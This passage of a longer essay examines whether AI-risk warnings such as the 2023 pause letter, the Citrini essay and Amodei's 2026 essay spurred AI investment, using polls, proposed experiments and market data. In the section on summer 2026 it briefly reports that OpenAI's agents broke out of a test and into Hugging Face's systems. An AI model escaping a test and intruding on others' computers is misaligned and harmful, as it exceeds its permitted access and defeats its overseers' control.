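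The extinction statement also had broad support. Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June, three days after the statement was published, and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that, of the people who gave reasons for disagreeing, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while only 5% thought AI could not cause harm.

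Both polls asked how much people worried about AI in daily life, so they allow a rough comparison before and after the statement. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% in April to 24% in June, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities summarised the change as a *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random person from June worried more than a random person from April, with ties counting as half. It was 52%, where 50% means no difference. If worry followed a bell curve, that would be a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations. Even this small change can't be attributed to the statement, because Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and a month of other AI news also came between the polls. The statement is unlikely to have caused a large increase in everyday worry unless something else was reducing worry at the same time.

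Neither report covers willingness to invest in AI, apply for a job in it or use it. The June poll included three other questions that its report leaves out.

### The few people who direct most of the money

Even a perfect experiment on the public could miss any effect the warnings had on investors. Four deals accounted for about 86% of the generative AI funding PitchBook had counted by late May 2023, and a few dozen people probably decided them. If one adult in 10,000 directs investment in AI companies, a group of 1,200 participants will usually contain none.

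An average over people also gives everyone equal weight, even though the largest investors have the most effect on total investment. Suppose 99 investors each put $1 million into AI and one company puts in $10 billion. A warning makes the 99 cut their investment by 10% and the company raise its by 1%. The average change across all 100 is a 9.9% cut, but total investment rises by about $90 million. An experiment could therefore correctly find that a warning made most investors less willing to invest, even if it raised total investment.

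Investors and founders also start with different knowledge from the public. A member of the public may learn from a headline that serious people consider AI powerful, but Satya Nadella, who was preparing Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in 2022, had little to learn from the pause letter on that point. Warnings might have changed his view of what competitors or regulators would do next, but a poll of the public would not detect that change.

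*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) studied people closer to AI development, randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk. It is a better control than reading nothing because it separates the effect of a warning from the effect of being reminded of AI. The study tested whether experts respond differently to different arguments for AI safety, so it concerns their opinions rather than where they work or invest.

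### What signatories and founders have said

People involved can describe motives that don't appear in any data series. Their accounts are most useful when they were given at the time, go against the speaker's interests, and come from people who were not chosen for their views. Few accounts meet all three conditions.

MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed signatories within two months of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried*, a course paper that was not peer reviewed. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Of two computer scientists, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and its reasons were wrong but saw "a potential for public impact". Most signatories wanted to get the attention of developers,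 regulators or the public.

The interviews are good evidence that these signatories were sincere and wanted publicity. They took place soon enough after the letter that memories had little time to shift, although everyone already knew how much coverage it had received. The sample is a larger problem, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. It includes only signatories, and only the quarter of those contacted who replied. A signatory who came to regret signing because the letter seemed to excite investors might well have ignored the email.

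The signatories, like most people in this dispute, could only guess at the letter's effects. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, believed it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He said it was impossible to know whether they would have rushed even faster without it, but he thought they had slowed down. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to build human-level AI would let researchers get in the way.

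#### Altman on Yudkowsky

Sam Altman's tweet of 3 February 2023 is the best-known testimony that someone who warns about AI can speed up its development. Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and called him "critical in the decision to start openai". The tweet has some value as evidence because Altman witnessed part of what he describes.

Altman, however, was recalling events from up to thirteen years earlier, in the middle of a quarrel. Smoking Robot presents the tweet as his answer to Yudkowsky's criticism of people building AI. Telling an opponent that he helped create what he fears is an effective retort, and it spreads the responsibility. Altman gave different explanations elsewhere. At a talk in London on 23 May 2023, he said he had entered AI because it was "the obvious next thing" to affect society, according to VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman’s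 talk in London*. That September he credited Elon Musk with attracting talent to OpenAI in its early days, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI*. These explanations may all be partly true, but they make it hard to take "more than anyone else" literally.

Other sources support the part about DeepMind. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg introduced Demis Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. These were introductions rather than warnings, and Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, so some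 of his influence came from enthusiasm rather than alarm.

Thiel's reasons do not fit the usual fear-of-missing-out story either. He was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because the idea was unpopular, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of the same book. A letter that put AI on front pages around the world would have made AI less attractive to an investor with those tastes.

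Accounts like Altman's also have a selection problem. Historians and journalists ask the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI what inspired them, but they have little reason to interview someone who read Yudkowsky in 2008 and decided to stay away from the field. Even if warnings had put off ten talented people for each one they attracted, the interviews would mostly feature the people they attracted.

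If Altman was entirely right about the past, Yudkowsky's influence helped cause OpenAI, and so ChatGPT and GPT-4. But that influence would have been present in 2023 with or without the pause letter, so it is not part of the letter's effect. The letter also had a different audience. In 2010, few investors considered human-level AI a serious prospect, and one introduction could change whether a company existed. By March 2023, Microsoft had already committed billions.

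#### What moved investors and founders in 2023

The available accounts from 2023 mostly cite products and competitors. When Microsoft launched its new Bing in February, Nadella announced that "a race starts today", and the founder of AptEdge cited ChatGPT and his investors' wishes. Both had products to sell, and Nadella spoke before either warning, so their statements do not rule out a later effect from the letter. An investor who invested in AI because a warning frightened him might also prefer to credit his own judgement of the product.

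*AI #16*, a 2023 newsletter on LessWrong, quotes Altman as losing the most sleep over the idea "that we already have done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". He was talking about the technology, not investment, as he added that there might have been something complicated in the system that OpenAI had not understood. The newsletter comments that the worry would make more sense if the mistake was getting everyone excited about AI.

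Private documents from the time are better evidence than recollections, since the writer doesn't yet know how things will turn out and isn't addressing the public. In an email of 1 October 2022, which Musk's lawsuit brought to light and Willison quotes, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that it release a small language model that people could run at home, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". He evidently thought a release could divert money from rivals, although the email cannot show that it would have. Similar documents from April 2023 would be valuable. If a venture firm's internal memo gave the pause letter as a reason to raise an offer, and a draft from before 28 March had a lower figure, that would be much stronger evidence than an interview years later.

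### An experiment with four groups

An experiment that tested the dispute directly would randomly assign investors or engineers to see a demonstration of a new AI capability, a warning, both or neither. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had roughly three of these groups, since headlines about AI's benefits partly resemble a demonstration, but no group read both those headlines and ones warning about AI. That combination matters most because GPT-4 was already out when people read the pause letter.

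People who do not see the demonstration or the warning would get neutral material of the same length. The average outcome in each group can then be written as follows:

| | Neutral article | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral video** | a | a + w |
| **Demonstration** | a + d | a + d + w + j |

Here d is the effect of the demonstration alone, w is the effect of the warning alone, and j is the extra effect of seeing both. For people who have seen the new capability, the effect of a warning is w + j, the difference between the two cells in the bottom row. In the first section's invented figures for GPT-4 and the letter, w was 5 and j was 35, so an experiment without the bottom row would have found only an eighth of the letter's effect.

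The experiment should measure a choice with real money at stake. Each investor might receive $1,000 to divide between a fund of AI companies and a broad share fund, and keep whatever it is worth a year later. If the share that people put into AI has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 390 people per group, or 1,570 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a warning effect of 5 points among those who saw the demonstration. They would need twice as many to detect a joint effect j of the same size. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists. With that many participants, the experiment could reliably detect a warning effect of about 6.7 points and a joint effect of about 9.4.

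For engineers, the experiment could count job applications over the following month, separately for companies training frontier models, AI safety groups and other employers. This would need more people, because few apply for a new job in any given month. If 4% of those who saw only the demonstration applied to a frontier company, detecting a rise to 6% among those who also read the warning would take about 1,860 engineers per group.

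Varying who signs the warning would also help. Brian Merchant's argument was mainly about executives who warn of the product they sell, so it fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. His argument would gain support if the same text attracted more money with Altman's name on it than with a retired professor's. If the names made no difference, the content of the warning would matter more than the seller's endorsement.

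Such an experiment could no longer recreate March 2023, because investors have already heard that AI might be catastrophic. Dividing $1,000 also differs from committing a fund's money while partners and competitors watch. Investors in 2023 knew that other investors had seen the letter, and some may have cared less about its argument than about how their rivals would react. The researchers could test part of this by telling a random half of those who read the warning that hundreds of other investors had also just read it.

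## Warnings and releases at other dates

People have also warned about AI at other times, and companies have released many models that no prominent warning followed. These dates could provide the comparison that the spring of 2023 lacks. With thirty releases, an analyst can compare what usually happens in the third week after a release without a warning to what happens in the few cases when there is one.

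### A regression over many dates

A simple model for pooling the dates gives releases, warnings and their combination separate effects:

```
Y(t) = a + r·R(t) + w·W(t) + j·R(t)·W(t) + c·N(t) + e(t)
```

Y(t) is the outcome on trading day t, such as the abnormal return on AI shares. R(t) is 1 during the fifteen trading days after a major release, and W(t) is 1 on the first day markets can react to a warning. N(t) measures other news, such as that day's change in interest rates.

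| Coefficient | Meaning | Dates that determine it |
|---|---|---|
| a | The usual change on a day with neither event | Ordinary days |
| r | The extra daily change soon after a release | Releases without a warning |
| w | The effect of a warning when no release is recent | Warnings far from any release |
| j | The extra effect of a warning that follows a release | Both kinds of warning |
| c | The effect of other news | All days |

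As in the four-group experiment, the relevant effect for the pause letter is w + j. If every warning in the data followed a release, W(t) and R(t)·W(t) would be identical, and the regression could estimate only w + j. That would be enough to answer the question about 2023, but it would not show whether a warning can promote AI without a striking new product having just been released.

The coefficient *a* matters because AI shares can rise without any event. Borri and colleagues found that an important part of the extra return on the most AI-exposed shares builds up gradually, not only around releases. Without *a*, the estimated effect of warnings would include some of that drift.

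A harder problem is that some releases raise interest more than others. Suppose a release as impressive as GPT-4 still raises daily searches for AI by 6% in its third week, an ordinary release raises them by 2%, and people publish warnings only after the impressive ones. The estimated effect of warnings would then be 4 percentage points too high, and adding more dates with the same pattern would not reduce the error. One remedy is to match each release that preceded a warning with others that raised searches by a similar amount in their first week, before the warning came out, though GPT-4 may not have a good match.

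The effect of warnings on share prices is also hard to measure. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that the usual estimates of abnormal returns are biased when the model of normal returns is wrong, as they think it almost certainly is. The bias is worst in volatile periods, over long windows and when the timing of events depends on market conditions. Warnings about AI tend to come when AI is advancing quickly, so their timing, at least, probably does depend on market conditions.

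### How few warnings there are

Suppose the data contain four warnings soon after releases and two far from any release, and that, as in the earlier example, abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3% soon after a release and 1.5% otherwise. With plenty of other days for comparison, w + j would have to be about 2.9% to be significant at the 5% level, while w would have to be about 2.1% and j about 3.6%. With twenty warnings soon after releases, the threshold for w + j would fall to 1.3%.

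Twenty independent warnings would be hard to find. On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned with a warning about extinction. Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Both followed a summer of security incidents involving AI systems. Counting them as two independent observations would overstate the evidence.

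Warnings far from any release are also becoming rare. Andrews and Farboodi's list has 16 release dates in 2025. If those dates fell at random, about 60% of trading days that year would come within fifteen trading days of one. The list covers only four companies, so including others would raise that share. Older warnings are easier to separate from releases, but the market for AI was so different then that their effect may not help much in estimating that of the 2023 warnings.

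#### Choosing only the famous ones

An analyst who lists warnings from memory will choose those that attracted attention, and attention is one of the outcomes under study. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three resignations over safety. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million, and a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. A study that included only Coxon's resignation would conclude that safety resignations cause enormous public interest.

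The same selection can make warnings appear to move share prices when they don't. If 50 warnings have no effect on AI shares, and the shares' daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, about nine of the warnings will still coincide by chance with a movement of more than 2% up or down. If journalists remember only those nine, the movements they remember will average about 2.7% in size.

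How famous a warning becomes also depends on when it appears. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from growing public anger about data centres, and from a cascade in which people found the claim more plausible because they kept seeing it. Either could also change how people feel about AI companies, so comparing famous warnings with obscure ones would partly measure the difference between September 2026 and quieter months.

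A better study would set a rule for which warnings to include before looking at any outcome. For instance, it could include every resignation from a leading laboratory in which the person publicly cited catastrophic risk. It would also favour warnings with dates fixed long in advance, because no one could have timed them to follow an AI release. Films and books are good candidates. Daniel Roher's documentary about AI risk came out in March 2026. He told the Hindustan Times, in *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, that he had expected it to have more impact, so a list of famous warnings would leave it out.

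### Five warnings outside 2023

| Warning | Nearest release | Main competing news |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter on AI research, 12 January 2015 | None comparable to ChatGPT | Switzerland drops its currency cap, 15 January |
| Statement on superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | OpenAI's web browser ChatGPT Atlas, 21 October | Anthropic's deal for up to a million Google chips, 23 October |
| The Citrini essay, 22 February 2026 | New security tool from Anthropic, shortly before | Higher US tariffs, 21 February |
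| AI employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 28 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | The Hugging Face breach, disclosed 16 July |
| Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", 12 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | Coxon's resignation, inflation, oil and an expected interest-rate rise |

The 2015 letter is the easiest to separate from a release, but it was hardly a warning. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts asked for research on making AI beneficial and avoiding its pitfalls, and described its potential benefits as huge. Musk co-founded OpenAI eleven months later, in December, but this is weak evidence that warnings speed up AI. He had been talking about the danger since at least 2014, and many other things could have influenced his decision in those eleven months.

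The October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. OpenAI released its browser the day before, and Anthropic announced its chip deal the day after, so even a one-day price reaction would be hard to interpret. No published analysis appears to cover prices or searches around either date.

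### The Citrini essay

The case that comes closest to a warning moving markets began on Sunday 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a fictional memo from June 2028, by which time AI agents have replaced so many office workers that US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. Companies put their wage savings into more AI, which leads to more layoffs, and laid-off workers stop spending and default on their mortgages. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises this scenario in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The essay's preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

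On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Stocks Get Hit on AI, Tariff Jitters as Bonds Rise* linked the essay to falls in delivery and payment shares. The closing figures come mostly from *Stock Market Update* (2026), a daily summary by Briefing.com, and the DoorDash figure is from Digital Today.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Connection with the essay | Other reported cause |
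|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | More than 6% | AI agents undercut delivery companies | – |
| American Express | 7.2% | Agents avoid card fees, and high earners spend less | – |
| KKR | 8.9% | Software companies default on private loans | Blue Owl, another investment firm, limited withdrawals |
| CrowdStrike | 9.9% | AI threatens software companies in general | Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws |
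| IBM | 13.1% | Weak | Anthropic's announcement that its AI could modernise COBOL, an old language used on IBM computers |
| Williams-Sonoma | 6.0% | Weak | Tariffs on imported goods |

The falls of DoorDash and American Express are the best evidence that the essay had an effect, because it described a threat to their kind of business and reporters gave no other specific reason for the falls. IBM's fall, the largest in the table, is better explained by a product announcement made that Monday. Anthropic's news means that this warning, too, came with something like a release.

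The tariff news was also substantial. President Trump had announced on Saturday that he would raise a new global tariff from 10% to 15%, and the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up his tariffs* (2026) put this first in its account of the day. At 6:13 that morning, before New York opened, Edwards's *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization that Trump* (2026) reported that shares in Asia and Europe had fallen and attributed the falls to tariffs.

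The timing within the day complicates the claim that the essay caused the fall in prices. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose before AI fears took hold. The essay had been public since Sunday, so investors who read it at the weekend could have sold when the market opened. Others may have read it only after trading began, or sold because they saw prices falling.

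Similar falls had happened without the essay. Fortune (2026) reported another round of selling over AI's threat to existing businesses on 13 February. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *People are getting fake news on their phones* that, by the time the essay appeared, software companies had lost some $2 trillion in value after Anthropic showed new capabilities. A fair placebo test would therefore compare 23 February with other days that month, when large falls in software shares were not unusual. No such study of the essay seems to be available, though one may exist.

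Commentators at the time mostly gave the essay partial credit. The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, wrote that it "may have played a role", and Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called it a partial cause. The Financial Times, quoted in Fortune (2026), more cautiously described a situation where blog posts now move shares, "or at least where people think that they do".

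#### The dispute over its economics

Most of the criticism was about whether the scenario could happen. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. He expected companies to adopt AI gradually, and argued that if they tried to automate everything at once, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Krugman accepted that AI might ruin particular industries, but saw no reason for total spending to collapse, since cheaper goods would leave other people with more to spend. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly objected that AI's owners could not earn billions from selling huge quantities of goods unless prices were low enough for most people to buy them.

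Despite these objections, the essay may have affected prices. Krugman noted that it contained no new facts, so if it moved any shares, it must have done so because a vivid story changed what investors believed or what they expected others to do. The claim that warnings advertise AI depends on the same kind of effect.

But share prices moved the wrong way to support that claim. Investors sold companies that AI might replace, and there is little sign that they moved the money into companies building AI. Microsoft fell 3.2% and Amazon 2.3%, and the Briefing.com summary reports no material gains in chip shares to offset the losses.

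#### Jobs and profits versus extinction

Investors can use a warning about jobs and profits to decide which shares to sell. For example, if AI agents can find the cheapest delivery service, DoorDash loses and its customers gain. An extinction warning does not help investors choose between companies, because nobody would be left to profit from buying or selling shares.

The Citrini essay also assumes that AI succeeds commercially. Its preface asks what happens if "our AI bullishness continues to be right" and that is bad for the economy. An investor could agree with the whole essay and still buy shares in chip makers. The extinction statement made no forecast about sales, and the pause letter called for a halt that would have delayed sales. The Citrini essay requested no action from governments or laboratories, so the reaction to it is weak evidence of how investors respond to the prospect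 of a moratorium.

For these reasons, a pooled regression should give the essay a separate coefficient from extinction warnings. With only one such essay, that coefficient would equal the effect of everything unusual about 23 February, including the tariffs.

### The summer of 2026 repeats the problem

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter of 28 July 2026, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 two trading days earlier, on Friday 24 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had disclosed a break-in, and it turned out that OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

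The breach adds a confounder that 2023 did not have. An AI system that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers gives people a reason to worry, but it also shows how capable the system is. An investor who became more excited about AI that week might have been reacting to the breach, to Opus 5 or to the letter. Controlling for releases would not remove the effect of the breach.

Nobody appears to have published price or search data for the letter. Any price reaction would have to be distinguished from ordinary movements, which were large. A week before the letter, according to NDTV Profit's *Chip Stocks Regain Spark*, AMD's shares rose about 5% in early trading after losing more than 8% in a week. Traders attributed the earlier fall to high valuations.

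#### Amodei's essay and chip shares

Amodei published his essay nine days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, a shorter gap than between GPT-4 and the pause letter. Sam Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. Price data are better for this case than for any other extinction-related warning, partly because financial reporters had the weekend to prepare for the reaction.

On Monday 14 September, a fund that tracks chip makers lost 5.3% while the S&P 500 lost 0.5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the technology sector fell 1.67%, but communication services, which include Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%. Shares of software companies such as Adobe and ServiceNow rose more than 3% that morning.

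In *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria offers an explanation. If AI progress slows, companies like Microsoft and Google can stop building data centres and keep earning money from those they have. Chip makers would lose sales because these customers would be saving their cash. If he is right, the warning was the opposite of advertising, since investors expected it to reduce spending on AI.

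The split between chip makers and their customers is reasonable evidence that the essay moved prices, because it fits a slowdown better than a general scare. But other news also put downward pressure on prices. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) also mentioned rising inflation, expensive oil and a likely interest-rate rise. Higher rates make data centres costlier to finance, so they too can hurt chip makers in particular. Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 may have added to the fall.

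Even if the essay caused most of the reaction, it was an unusual warning. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, so he gave investors information about the industry's future purchases that most signatories of the pause letter could not. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no laboratory had announced a halt to training.

The fall was also brief. By Thursday, Intel had risen 10% in a day to its highest price in more than two months, according to Mint's *Chip stocks surge*, and other chip makers had gained for several days. The Federal Reserve had raised rates on Wednesday, removing some uncertainty. A month later, chip shares fell much further, losing 11.4% in one week, with no prominent warning that could explain the drop. CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months* attributed the loss to inflation and doubts about whether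 spending on AI would pay off.

There is even less evidence on private funding. On the day of the fall, International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* mentioned unconfirmed reports that Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If the reports were right, the talks had presumably begun before the essay, so they do not show that the essay attracted the money, though they do suggest that it had not immediately deterred Nvidia.

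#### Searches in September and October

Searches show that concern about AI grew that month. *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, in Independent en Español, reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% from August to September, and connects the increase with Coxon's resignation. That is at least a 51-fold rise, but the article gives no starting level, so the phrase may still have been rare. An increase from one search in ten million to about five in a million would be the same percentage.

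The article also reports increases of more than 500% in searches for water purification tablets and for how to make stone tools. Nibble, which makes a learning app, analysed that trend and linked it to people's reliance on their phones for practical knowledge. Monthly figures can't separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of Amodei's essay or the release of Astra. They also measure fear, and there appears to be no comparable analysis of searches for "invest in AI" or "OpenAI API".

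US searches for "superintelligence" now partly reflect politics, which makes it harder to use them to compare the statement of October 2025 with the warnings of 2026. Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reports that US searches for "super intelligence" tripled as President Trump adopted the term as his name for AI, while the rest of the world took little notice. An analyst could use searches from other countries instead, or end the American series before he began using the term.
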